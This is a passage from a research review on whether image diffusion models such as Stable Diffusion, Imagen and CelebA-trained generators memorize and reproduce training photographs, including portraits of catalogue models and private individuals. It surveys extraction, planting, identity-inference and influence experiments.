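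Many outputs were less clear. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often deforms faces, and some pictures combined features of several people. One had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Such a mixture is not a near-copy of either photograph and may not be a recognizable likeness of anyone, although a distinctive tattoo could still identify the person who has it.

The team had judged the copies by eye, so they checked their labels with 70 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a source photograph and two pictures generated from the same prompt, and chose which of the two pictures, if any, contained copied elements. The answers supported the team's labels. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks, which is a minor weakness because the task needed no expertise.

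Yarkoni and colleagues tested the cause directly in a second experiment by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on photographs of a coffee mug with patterns pasted over one region. When the patterns looked crude, the model reproduced the photographs around them. When trained on realistic product mock-ups, it did not, but it still blended their elements and repeated individual objects. Pairing a fixed phrase with a mostly fixed picture can therefore cause template copying, though the strength of the effect depends on the pictures.

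It is harder to say how often this happens to ordinary users. The team searched two collections of real prompts for its product phrases and found them in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, less than 0.2% in both cases. They then ran 35 of the shortest matching prompts, and 15 produced template copies. Longer prompts would probably produce copies less often, because the product phrase has less influence on the picture. Most of the product categories show no people, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 67 templates contain a face.

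Existing safeguards worked poorly on these copies. A published detection method classified about 60% of the team's test pictures correctly, and nearly half of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. A related method for preventing copies cut the number of phrases that produced a template from 28 to 22.

### People who are paid to be photographed

Catalogue and stock models fall between public figures and typical private individuals. Their faces may appear on thousands of pages because shops and picture libraries find the photographs useful, but their names usually don't appear, and most of them have no public role.

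Catalogue models are better evidence about fame than the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, who is at least a minor public figure, because people do not search for unnamed T-shirt models and news sites do not write about most of them. If Stable Diffusion can reproduce such a person, fame is not necessary for memorization. The repeated photograph and product phrase are enough to explain it.

The missing name also makes the copying hard to discover. A public figure can check by typing their own name into a generator, but a catalogue model who did this would probably see a stranger's face, because the training captions never linked the name to the photograph. A filter that blocks prompts with real people's names would also not stop a prompt for a blue T-shirt, even if that prompt reproduced the photograph.

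These models agreed to appear in pictures and were paid for it, but they agreed only to advertise particular products, so they still have grounds for complaint. Yarkoni and colleagues point out that a generator now supplies the kind of pictures these people earn their living from, and that users may assume the face is synthetic. Users who assume this have little reason to be careful about where the picture ends up.

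Some datasets now exclude many stock photographs. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.4 million pictures that came from blocked websites, including Shutterstock, Getty and Dreamstime. The filter works by website, so it would miss a stock photograph that a dentist had bought and posted on their own page. If several buyers posted the same photograph without altering it much, deduplication should reduce the copies to one.

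Aubin and colleagues also had several AI models write new captions for every picture. Varied captions could weaken the link between a product phrase and a particular photograph, but nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces template copying.

Unlike catalogue photographs, most private individuals' holiday photographs do not exist in hundreds of versions with one region changed, so template copying gives little reason to expect a model to reproduce them. The risk would rise if a shop or a meme generator started using someone's picture as a template.

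### Near-copy tests of current generators

Yarkoni and colleagues also tried their prompts on three generators from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three produced some template copies, but the copying was weaker than in older models. A prompt for an "Essential T-Shirt", which had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 return a catalogue model, still led Midjourney v6.1 to produce pictures that closely resembled the source. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one beach-towel photograph, but its output still showed a person in a recognizable pose from that photograph.

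These examples show that newer training methods had not eliminated template copying by 2024. They don't show how common it is, because the paper gives no counts for the three generators. The team also mainly used phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it may have missed different templates that newer generators memorized. DeepFloyd, for example, reproduced some that the team had not found in Stable Diffusion.

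Few systematic tests for memorization cover newer models. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux for memorization. Hong and colleagues applied their search to Stable Diffusion 3, but their main counts cover only older models. Stability AI's published comparison covers small models that the company trained for the test. New research on preventing copies also often uses old generators. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), for instance, evaluates its method on Webster's 500 captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

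Most generators released in 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published near-copy test. These include open models such as FLUX.2, Z-Image and Mage-Flow, and the closed generators from OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. It is therefore unknown whether any of them can reproduce a private person's photograph, or even a widely copied publicity portrait.

Closed generators are especially hard for outsiders to test. Researchers can't search the training data, so they must look for a matching picture on the web, and a match there doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. They also have limited control over the random start and can't always generate hundreds of pictures per prompt. If a small test finds no copies, that is weak evidence that the generator hasn't memorized any. In the 2023 search, about 1 in 3,300 captions of heavily duplicated pictures led to a near-copy. At that rate, a researcher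 who tried 1,000 such captions would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one.

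## Images that occur once or a few times in the training set

Most photographs of private individuals have few copies online, and shops don't use them as templates. Google's Imagen reproduced at least three images that occurred only once in its training data. In experiments with small models, however, near-copies usually appeared only when researchers had added an image to the training data several times. Even so, some of those models had stored images that they never generated.

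### Unusual images in Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues thought the most compelling attack would recover images with few or no duplicates. They couldn't try every image, so they concentrated on outliers, training images unlike the rest. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that a model can expose a small group of outliers while revealing little about most of its data. Researchers in that work found outliers by training hundreds of models on different subsets, which was not feasible here because training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars.

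The team used a score that took less compute. They embedded each training image with CLIP and calculated its average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the images with the highest scores.

On Imagen, the attack targeted the 500 most unusual training images and recovered 3, each of which occurred only once in the training set. On Stable Diffusion, it targeted 10,000 and recovered none. At Imagen's rate of 0.6%, it would have recovered about 60, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even on Imagen, the attack succeeded about a quarter as often on these unusual images as on the most duplicated ones, where the rate was 2.3%.

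Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity and to its longer training on fewer images. This is plausible, but the two models differ in all these factors, so the attack can't show which one mattered.

The three images are the best evidence that a large generator can reproduce a picture that appears only once in its training set. The team did not publish these or the other images from Imagen, so nobody outside the company knows whether any of the three shows a face.

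The score also makes ordinary portraits unlikely targets. A head-and-shoulders photograph probably has thousands of close neighbours in a web dataset, so it would rank far below a strange diagram or a corrupted file. The search therefore probably included few ordinary photographs of people, and the zero result for Stable Diffusion is weak evidence about whether it memorizes them.

The same team found many more near-copies in small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They generated about a million pictures and recovered 1,280 training images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the same procedure still recovered 986. These may include many images that occurred only once, or the deduplication tool may have missed some near-duplicates. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello support the second explanation in later work,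 reporting that the images recovered by sampling from a public CIFAR-10 model belong to clusters of near-duplicates.

### Planting images at known copy counts

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding the images themselves. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) started with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added pictures from four sources. Some were CIFAR-10 pictures that the model would not otherwise see, and others showed kinds of object missing from CIFAR-10. The more unusual additions were photographs of house numbers and coloured handwritten digits. The team excluded images with a near-duplicate in CIFAR-10.

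They planted six images from each source at each copy count (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), bringing the training set to 11,512 entries. They trained a second model with different planted images, so each model could serve as a control for the other. Neither model used prompts. They generated 100,000 images from each model and counted near-copies.

The results are easiest to judge against the perfect network, the one that minimizes its training loss completely. Its guess is an average of the training images, weighted by copy count and by closeness to the noisy picture $x$. The closeness weight of training image $x_i$ is

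$$w_i=e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. This network would finish on a training image every time, and would choose each one in proportion to its copy count. As *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) points out, anything new that a real diffusion model produces comes from its failure to reach this optimum.

For an image planted once, the expected number of near-copies from this pure copier is

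$$100{,}000\times\frac{1}{11{,}512}\approx 8.7$$

The trained models produced essentially no near-copies of images planted only a few times. The main text reports none for images planted fewer than 8 times, but an appendix gives a maximum of 0.25 per image for those planted up to 4 times. Even the higher figure is about 1/35 of the pure copier's 8.7.

| Copy count | Near-copies per image expected from a pure copier | Near-copies per image from the trained models |
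|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | At most 0.25 |
| 2 | 17 | At most 0.25 |
| 4 | 35 | At most 0.25 |
| 8 | 69 | 1.3 to 13.6 |
| 16 | 139 | At least 1 |
| 32 | 278 | At least 1 |

Chance can't explain the absence of near-copies. The two models' training sets together included 48 images planted once, and models that only copied their training images would have produced about 417 near-copies of those 48. The models had evidently learned to generate new pictures.

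The number of near-copies also rose faster than the number of training copies, increasing at least fivefold between 4 and 8 copies. Another of the team's experiments suggests that heavily repeated images can be overrepresented in a model's output. The team trained a model on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 images repeated between 2 and 800 times. Those images made up about 20% of the training entries, but near-copies of them made up 33% of the generated pictures.

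If large generators behave like these models, they are much more than 800 times as likely to reproduce a publicity portrait with 800 copies as they are to reproduce a photograph posted once. This is uncertain because these models are tiny and their images are only 32 pixels wide.

### Stored images that sampling does not return

An image's absence from the output doesn't prove that the network no longer stores it. López Amado and colleagues tested for storage by giving each model a clean image labelled as noisy. A network that had stored the image should leave it almost unchanged, while one that hadn't should shift it towards a blur or a generic texture.

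They repeated the test at different supposed noise levels and found the highest level at which the image still moved by no more than 20% of its own size, which they call the critical scale. They flagged a planted image as memorized if its critical scale was above that of 95% of comparison images from the same source that the model had not seen. This rule therefore wrongly flags about 5% of unseen images.

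The test flagged 8 of the 12 coloured digits that the team had planted once and all 12 that they had planted twice. The comparison images were also coloured digits, so the models must have learned something about the particular images as well as the general type. The test typically flagged house numbers only once there were 4 copies, and both kinds of ordinary object picture only once there were 8. Sampling needed about 8 copies for every source, however unusual the image was.

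Of the planted images that never appeared in the output, the test flagged 88% of the coloured digits but only 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Some of these images had more than one copy, so the figures do not apply to images planted once. The digits had somewhat larger pixel values and less variation between neighbouring pixels than the other pictures, although the team had tried to match them. These differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the same digits had much higher critical scales in the model trained on them than in the other model.

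The perfect network's weights show why an unusual image can be easy to store. Suppose the training set has $N$ entries, the planted image has $k$ copies, and every other image is at distance $d$ from it. At the planted image itself, its copies have a total weight of $k$, and the other images together have about $N e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. The planted image dominates until the two are equal, which happens at

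$$\sigma_c\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(N/k)}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

where $\theta=k/N$ is the image's share of the training set and the logarithm is natural. Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale. Adding copies has a much weaker effect. In a training set of 11,512, one copy gives a critical scale of about $0.23d$ and 32 copies give about $0.29d$, an increase of 26%.

This formula describes how the critical scale changes but only approximates its value. López Amado and colleagues calculated that the true value for a single neighbour is 13 to 26% lower than the formula gives, at shares between one in a million and one in a hundred. They also found that distance and copy count had almost exactly the predicted effects in the perfect network for their actual training set. In the trained models, distance was again the stronger factor, but extra copies mattered more than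 the formula predicts, partly because each copy gives the network more training on the image.

Distance has no such effect on how often the perfect network generates an image, which depends only on $\theta$. López Amado and colleagues use this difference to explain why the models stored isolated images without generating them. An isolated image can be stable at low noise, but sampling rarely reaches it because its share of the training set is so small.

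The small share is only part of the explanation, because a network that only copied its training images would still have returned each image about nine times. The trained network must also be worse at guiding noise towards the image. For coloured digits planted once, the median critical scale was 1.46 in the trained models, against 6.85 for the perfect network. Generation starts at much higher noise, and by the time the noise falls to 1.46, the picture has probably already settled into a different form. For ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures planted once, the trained models' critical scale was about 0.45, about the same as for images they had never seen.

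### Who could recover a stored image

Anyone who runs the critical-scale test already has the image, so the test is not extraction. Nasr and colleagues tested what models can recover when only part of an image is available. They hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had models fill it in from the right half, with 5,000 attempts per image. The best reconstructions were substantially closer to the original when the image had been in the training set. Someone with a cropped photograph and full access to a generator might therefore recover more than they could with a prompt. Nobody appears to have shown this for a photograph of a private person that occurs only once in the training set.

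Many training images leave traces in a model that are too weak for it to reproduce the images. In the CIFAR-10 models, a membership inference attack that compared each model's loss with that of other models correctly identified 71% of training images at a false alarm rate of 1%, while sampling recovered only a few percent. Nasr and colleagues inserted pictures of random noise, which are extreme outliers, and found that some left the strongest measurable trace after only two copies.

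The critical-scale test is much less sensitive to ordinary images. In the model trained on all of CIFAR-10, it could barely distinguish training images that occurred once from unseen ones. Given one of each, it would rank the training image higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test could miss a weak trace that a more sensitive membership inference attack would find.

Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, propose a more direct test of whether a model has memorized a particular image. Before training, a developer adds a border in a random shade of grey to every picture. After training, the tester gives the model the picture and its caption and has it fill in the border. The shade is unrelated to the picture's content, so a model that consistently gets it right must have stored information about that picture. The method requires borders in the training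 data, so outsiders can't apply it to existing commercial generators. Kriplani and colleagues have released a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained with these borders, which would let researchers test images that never appear in sampled output.

It is not known how many unduplicated photographs the original Stable Diffusion stores. López Amado and colleagues ran their test on version 1.4, but used pictures Webster had already found the model could reproduce. The test separated these pictures from ordinary training images very well. They didn't compare unduplicated training photographs with photographs from outside the training set, which would be needed to answer the question.

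### Whether unusual images are more likely to come back

The planted images suggest that being unusual helps a picture to be stored but does not make sampling return it. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, seem to find the opposite. In their theory, what matters is how many training images lie near a given point:

$$n(x)=P\times p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

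Here $P$ is the size of the training set and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn image falls within a fixed distance of $x$. If $n(x)$ is large, the model can blend many neighbours into a new picture. If $n(x)$ is close to zero, any output in that region tends to collapse onto a single training image. In the formal result, the boundary between these two cases is sharp only in the limit of very high-dimensional data.

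Researchers trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and matched each generated picture to its nearest training image. Pictures near isolated training images were more often copies than pictures near typical ones. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where training images were dense and lasted longest where they were sparse. The trend was similar for celebrity portraits.

The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. Merger and Goldt appear to measure how often an output copies a particular training image when that image is its nearest match. López Amado and colleagues measure how often an image appears among all outputs. A model could rarely generate anything near an isolated photograph and still copy it in most of those cases. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the experiments also used different training set sizes and definitions of a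 copy.

Imagen's three outliers show that a large model can sometimes return unusual images when prompted with their captions. But they don't show that outliers are more vulnerable than ordinary unduplicated images, because the team didn't attack a comparison group of ordinary ones. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) provides contrary evidence from artificial data, on which models copied common examples first.

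### Why 8 copies here and 100 in Stable Diffusion are not comparable

In the planting experiment, near-copies appeared once an image had about 8 copies in the training set, while most images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100. These results don't show that Stable Diffusion needs about 12 times as many copies, or that 8 copies of a private photograph are enough for a web-scale generator to reproduce it.

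The training sets differ greatly in size. Eight copies among 11,512 entries is about 1 in 1,400, while 100 copies among 160 million is 1 in 1.6 million. Stable Diffusion therefore reproduced images that were about 1,100 times rarer relative to the size of its training set.

The prompt probably explains much of this. The planting experiment had no captions, so each image competed with the whole training set. In the perfect network, a caption changes the images' weights just as changing their copy counts would, so a portrait competes mainly with the other pictures that share its caption.

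By the same logic, the perfect network should reproduce a photograph with a unique caption every time, even if the training set contains only one copy. When the team applied its caption-based method to the 10,000 outliers, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of them, although many of their captions were probably unique. The model is therefore far from a pure copier, and the formula alone can't predict a private person's risk.

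López Amado and colleagues planted images at low copy counts, while the main search of Stable Diffusion started with the most duplicated images and so had few chances to find near-copies of rarer ones. The planting experiment counted even a single near-copy among 100,000 pictures, but the Stable Diffusion search required nearly the same picture to appear at least 10 times out of 500. Images planted at 8 copies came back at most 14 times per 100,000, so the Stable Diffusion rule would almost certainly have missed them.

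Small models are also trained on each image many more times. In the planting experiment, training went through the dataset roughly 170 times, which is impractical with 160 million images. López Amado and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size separately by training identical models for the same number of steps on datasets of 100 to 50,000 images, each included once. With 500 images or fewer, at least half of the outputs were copies. With 2,000 images, only 4 of 50,000 outputs were copies, and with 10,000 or more, none were.

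Even with a fixed training set size, no single number of copies determines whether a model memorizes an image. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted images in the training data of small generators that take one of ten labels as a prompt. They trained the generators with flow matching, a family of methods that includes rectified flow. When a target image had 4 copies and its label covered 25 other images, they extracted all 30 targets. With 400 other images under the label, they extracted 2 of 30, close to the 3% rate at which their detector reported matches for images the model had never seen.

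The variety of the other images mattered more than their number. In a second experiment, each label had 400 other training entries. The team extracted 81% of the targets when these entries were 25 images repeated 16 times each, but 18% when they were 400 different images. The results were almost the same when the other images showed a different kind of object and shared only the target's label, so competing images evidently don't have to resemble the target.

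By a rough estimate from Yin and colleagues' statistical model, a target image needs about 6 times as many copies to have the same chance of extraction when there are 16 times as many different images under its label. With a measure of similarity closer to human perception, it needs about 18 times as many copies.

When the team varied the brightness and contrast of each copy by up to 10% and added faint noise, the copies had at least 98% of the effect of identical ones. A photograph that several people repost with mild filters should therefore have almost the same effect as several identical copies, although the team did not test crops or added text.

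These results suggest that obscurity may not always protect people. A person's name in a caption could act like one of Yin and colleagues' labels. A celebrity's name accompanies thousands of different photographs, which should make any one of them harder to reproduce. A private individual with an unusual name may have only two or three captioned photographs online, which could make each one easier to reproduce. A few reposts might then increase the risk of memorization more than they would for a celebrity's photograph. Nobody appears to have tested this in a web-scale generator, and many private photographs have no name in the caption.

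## Generators trained on portraits that each appear once

A private person's portrait usually has few or no copies in a training set, and often no name in its caption. Several teams have studied something close to this case by training small generators from scratch on CelebA, a public dataset of 202,599 cropped and aligned photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Most of these generators take no prompt and so never receive a name, which means the celebrities' fame can't influence the training. Each portrait normally appears once in the dataset. However, the teams train on each portrait thousands of times, which is impractical with web-scale data.

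### Training time and the size of the set

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA portraits, which they had shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted how many were copies. A generated picture $\hat{x}$ counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training portrait $x^{(1)}$ as from the second nearest, $x^{(2)}$:

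$$\lVert \hat{x}-x^{(1)}\rVert<\tfrac{1}{3}\,\lVert \hat{x}-x^{(2)}\rVert$$

This rule excludes copies of duplicated portraits, because if a portrait appeared twice in the set, even a perfect copy would be equally far from both instances. The copies the team counted were therefore of portraits without a near-duplicate.

Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the set. Copying started at a time that grew in proportion to the number of portraits $n$:

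$$\tau_{\text{copy}}\approx 300\,n\ \text{steps}$$

For 1,024 portraits, this gives about 307,000 steps. A network trained on that many portraits produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its pictures were copies after 1.62 million. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 portraits would start copying before its pictures reached their best quality.

After 11 million training steps on 32,768 portraits, the network still denoised unseen portraits almost as well as those it had trained on. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that above a size that depends on the network, the network can't memorize a training set however long it trains.

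One explanation is that networks copy a portrait once they have seen it often enough. For sets of at least 512 portraits, each training step used 512 of them. Copying began after 300 steps per portrait in the set, so by then the network had seen each portrait about 154,000 times, regardless of the set's size.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation on sets of 128 to 512 portraits by training the network on every portrait in the set once per step. If the explanation were right, copying should have started at the same step for every set. It still started later for larger sets, in proportion to their size. At 300 steps for each portrait in the set, the network would start copying a set of 128 after training on each portrait 38,400 times, and a set of 512 after 153,600 times.

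They conclude that a larger set gives the network a harder function to learn. A network that fit the training set perfectly would move a slightly noisy face towards the nearest training portrait, so its output would change abruptly midway between two portraits. More portraits mean more of these abrupt changes. Neural networks tend to learn gradual patterns first. The features that faces share are gradual patterns, and learning them takes about the same time whatever the set's size, while learning the abrupt changes takes longer as the set grows. The team derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network trained on artificial data.

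The figures can also be read in terms of each portrait's share of training. Each portrait contributes $1/n$ of the average update, whether a step uses 512 portraits or all of them, so copying began once each had contributed the equivalent of about 300 full updates. Bonnaire and colleagues did not test duplicated portraits, but if the same holds for them, a portrait with ten copies would reach that point in about a tenth of the time. Dataset size and copy count would then both matter because they determine a portrait's share of training.

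The figure of 300 steps doesn't apply to large generators. At that rate, Stable Diffusion would start copying an image with 100 copies among its 160 million only after 480 million steps, far more than its developers ran, yet the model reproduces such images. One reason may be the training algorithm. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on the portraits. When they tried Adam, a more common algorithm, on artificial data, copying took far fewer steps, though it still began later for larger sets. Wider networks also started copying sooner, and captions in large generators reduce the number of images that compete with one another.

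Other experiments show what a network learns before it starts copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models trained on 2,048 CelebA portraits each, with none in common. At first they generated nearly identical images, so those images can't have depended much on any particular portrait. The models diverged once memorization began. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) had already used the same kind of comparison to show that denoising networks stop memorizing faces as the training set grows.

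### Common and unusual faces

Some portraits are copied much earlier than others, and *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that ordinary-looking faces tend to come first. The experiments used a network with 109 million parameters, trained on CelebA portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. The network generated 50,000 pictures at each checkpoint, and the same one-third rule identified copies. Copies eventually made up 98% of the output with 1,000 training portraits and 29.2% with 10,000. These percentages don't show what share of the training portraits the model could reproduce.

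The team defined an ordinary face by its attributes. CelebA labels each portrait as having or lacking 40 features, such as baldness or lipstick. They discarded two of the labels as unreliable and fitted a statistical model to the other 38:

$$\log p(\sigma)=\sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j+\text{constant}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the portrait has attribute $i$ and −1 if it doesn't. $h_i$ reflects how common attribute $i$ is, and $J_{ij}$ reflects how strongly attributes $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together. A bald man gets a low probability because baldness is rare, and a bald woman gets an even lower one.

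For each portrait, the team recorded the first checkpoint at which any of the 50,000 generated pictures was a copy of it. On average, portraits with more probable attributes were copied earlier. The trend was less regular in the run with 1,000 portraits.

Their explanation is that models memorize common parts before whole images. They first studied this in strings of symbols built from fixed rules, where they could identify every part. All 20,000 training strings were different, yet the model reproduced those made of common parts first. It also reused long pieces of training strings before it copied many whole ones. In a related sign, the CelebA models generated too many faces with common attributes shortly before they began copying.

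If portraits behave like these strings, removing duplicate photographs doesn't make the remaining ones equally safe from memorization. A standard headshot shares its pose, lighting and background with many others, and deduplication leaves all of them in the training set.

This seems to contradict the view that outliers are the most exposed. Merger and Goldt found that pictures generated near isolated training images were more often copies. One way to compare the two results is to break down how often a model copies the average portrait of a given type:

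$$\text{copies per portrait}=\frac{M}{n}\times\frac{q}{s}\times c$$

$M$ is the number of generated pictures and $n$ the number of training portraits. The type makes up a share $s$ of the training portraits and a share $q$ of the generated pictures, and $c$ is the fraction of generated pictures of that type that are copies.

Merger and Goldt's result is mainly about $c$, which may well be higher for unusual faces. A measurement of when each portrait first appears among 50,000 pictures also depends on $q/s$, which falls for unusual faces when the model generates too many ordinary ones. Suppose bald men make up 2% of the training portraits but only 1% of the generated pictures, so $q/s = 0.5$. Even if the model copies 1.5 times as often when it generates a bald man ($c = 1.5$), it would copy each bald man's portrait only 0.75 times as often as the average portrait.

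Group size alone can't reconcile the results. In Merger and Goldt's experiments on CelebA, people wearing hats were more likely to be memorized, but the model generated fewer copies of them in total because few portraits show hats. If the model generates hats as often as they occur in training, $q/s$ is 1, and each person in a hat is still more exposed than average.

The one-third rule also makes it easier for a generated picture to count as a copy of an isolated portrait. If the second-nearest portrait is 12 units away, the picture can be almost 4 units from the nearest one and still count as a copy. In a crowded region, where the second-nearest portrait is 6 units away, the limit is 2 units. Merger and Goldt used a similar rule with stricter cut-offs, so some of the apparent exposure of outliers could come from how copies are counted.

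In the experiments with strings, models copied rarer examples as training continued, so an unusual appearance may only delay copying. A portrait can also be stored without appearing in the output, as López Amado and colleagues found for planted outliers. Measuring $q/s$ and $c$ for the same faces in the same model, along with a test for storage, would show whether the two results conflict. Until someone does this, neither an ordinary nor an unusual appearance is good evidence that a portrait is safe.

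### Steering a model towards its training portraits

Copies may be rare in a model's normal output but easier to find with a targeted search. Captions can steer a text-to-image generator during such a search. For models that don't take prompts, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, built a substitute for captions from the model's own output.

They generated a large number of pictures and sorted them into 100 clusters with a copy-detection network. After discarding clusters whose members were too dissimilar, they trained a classifier to recognize the remaining clusters in noisy pictures. During generation, the classifier pushed each picture towards a chosen cluster $y$:

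$$g(x_t)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\lambda\,\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$$

The first term is the direction in which the original model would move the noisy picture $x_t$. The second is the direction that makes cluster $y$ more likely, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The method doesn't require the training portraits, but in the main experiments it required full access to the model's parameters.

The team tried this on models trained on three versions of CelebA, with portraits of 128 by 128 pixels. The table gives the share of generated pictures that resembled a training portrait, as measured by the copy-detection score:

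| Training set | Pictures generated | Score 0.5–0.6, normal | Score 0.5–0.6, steered | Score above 0.6, normal | Score above 0.6, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 51,200 | 0.596% | 2.227% | 0.044% | 0.141% |
| CelebA-25000 | 50,000 | 0.100% | 1.842% | 0% | 0.030% |
| Full CelebA | 5,120 | 0% | 0.273% | 0% | 0.023% |

Steering clearly helps find close matches, but they remain rare. The 0.141% for CelebA-HQ-FI is about 72 pictures, and the 0.030% for CelebA-25000 is 15. The figure for full CelebA is roughly one picture, too few to estimate a reliable rate. Training made about 3,000 passes through CelebA-HQ-FI and about 1,000 through each of the other two sets, which may partly explain why copying was most common for CelebA-HQ-FI.

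Even some of the pictures that scored above 0.6 may not be near-copies. MONET's developers used a cut-off of 0.75 for duplicates, and cropped, aligned portraits resemble one another more than ordinary web pictures do. In normal sampling from the models trained on full CelebA and CelebA-25000, 5% of pictures scored above about 0.40 against their closest training image, compared with a 5% threshold of 0.215 for Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues report much higher rates for scores of 0.4 to 0.5, including 20.5% for CelebA-25000, but many of those matches could be similar faces in similar poses.

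How many different portraits a search recovers depends on how many pictures it generates. If each generated picture has a chance $p_i$ of being a copy of portrait $i$, the expected number of different portraits among $M$ pictures is

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^M\right]$$

A portrait that the model returns on average once per million pictures has about a 5% chance of appearing in a search of 50,000 pictures and a 63% chance in a search of a million. A search that recovers nothing can therefore set an upper limit on how often a model returns a particular portrait, but can't show that the model never returns it. Chen and colleagues generated a million pictures with a CelebA-HQ-FI model and found that the number of different portraits closely followed the formula behind these percentages.

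### Testing for a person instead of a photograph

A person may want to know whether a developer trained a model on any photograph of them, even if they don't know which one. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Vora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem identity inference. The researchers trained several types of diffusion model on CelebA and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people.

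Their test takes several photographs of one person, covers parts of the face, adds noise, and has the model reconstruct them. It measures the reconstruction error throughout the denoising process and combines the results into a score:

$$S=e^{-(\mu+\sigma)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average error and $\sigma$ is how much the error varies, both averaged over the photographs. Small, steady errors give a score near 1. The test classifies the person as part of the training set if the score is at least 0.5.

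With eight photographs per person, the test worked best on latent diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, with 92% accuracy on LFW and 78% on CelebA. The accuracy may be lower on CelebA because it has about 15 times as many photographs, so each one may affect the model less. The results for another type of model are hard to interpret because the paper's table gives accuracies of 73% and 82%, while the text describes performance only slightly better than guessing.

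The test also needs full access to the model, and the models tested were much smaller than commercial generators. The test could help someone who suspects that a small face generator was trained on their photographs, but these results don't show that it would work on a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures.

Vora and colleagues also report a 91.6% success rate for what they call data extraction. The attacker starts with a photograph of the person, keeps some regions of the face and hides the rest. The attacker then has the model fill in the picture many times and groups the results into ten candidates. The attack succeeds if at least one candidate visibly resembles a training photograph.

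This is much easier than recovering a near-copy from nothing. The model receives part of the person's face, so some resemblance is expected even if it has memorized no photographs. The 91.6% therefore doesn't measure how often diffusion models return training portraits.

### Removing one portrait or one person

The most direct way to measure a portrait's influence is to retrain the model without it. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how the computer scientists Zheng Dai and David Gifford avoided retraining the whole model for each image. They built generators from many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data. Switching off the networks trained on a portrait left exactly the generator they would have had without that portrait in the data.

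They built 24 such generators from sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, drawn from seven public collections that included CelebA. For each generated picture $x$, they compared the versions produced after different removals and recorded the largest change:

$$R(x)=\max_i\,d(x,\,x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the version without item $i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. An item could be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the images by one artist. As the number of training images $n$ grew, $R$ shrank roughly as $n^{-a}$ for some positive $a$. In large sets, removing every photograph of one person often left the generated picture unchanged.

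One photograph is a smaller fraction of a larger set, which could explain part of the effect. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test, removing the same fraction from sets of every size, and the influence still declined as the sets grew. They also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale to check that switching off networks had not caused the result.

Removing an unduplicated portrait from the training set should substantially change a generated face that is a near-copy of it, so a tiny $R$ is good evidence that a particular picture is not such a copy. The result also fits the other CelebA experiments, in which copying became rarer as the training set grew.

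The model may still have memorized some portraits, because the test examines only the pictures that were generated for it. In Chen and colleagues' steered search of CelebA-25000, about 1 picture in 3,300 closely matched a training portrait, and normal sampling found no match that close. Such rare cases would barely affect the average influence, and a small sample could miss them.

Duplicates cause a different problem. If 95 of the 100 pictures with one caption are copies of the same photograph, removing one copy would only reduce that photograph's share of the perfect network's first guess from 95% to 94.9%. Each copy would appear to have almost no influence, even though the output was almost entirely the photograph. Removing all the copies together would reveal the photograph's influence, but in a web dataset someone would first have to find them.

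Vora and colleagues could often tell whether a person was in a model's training set by giving the model photographs of that person. Removing the person's photographs from the training set might change how the model reconstructs that face without visibly changing the other faces it generates, so low influence on generated pictures doesn't rule out membership or identity inference.

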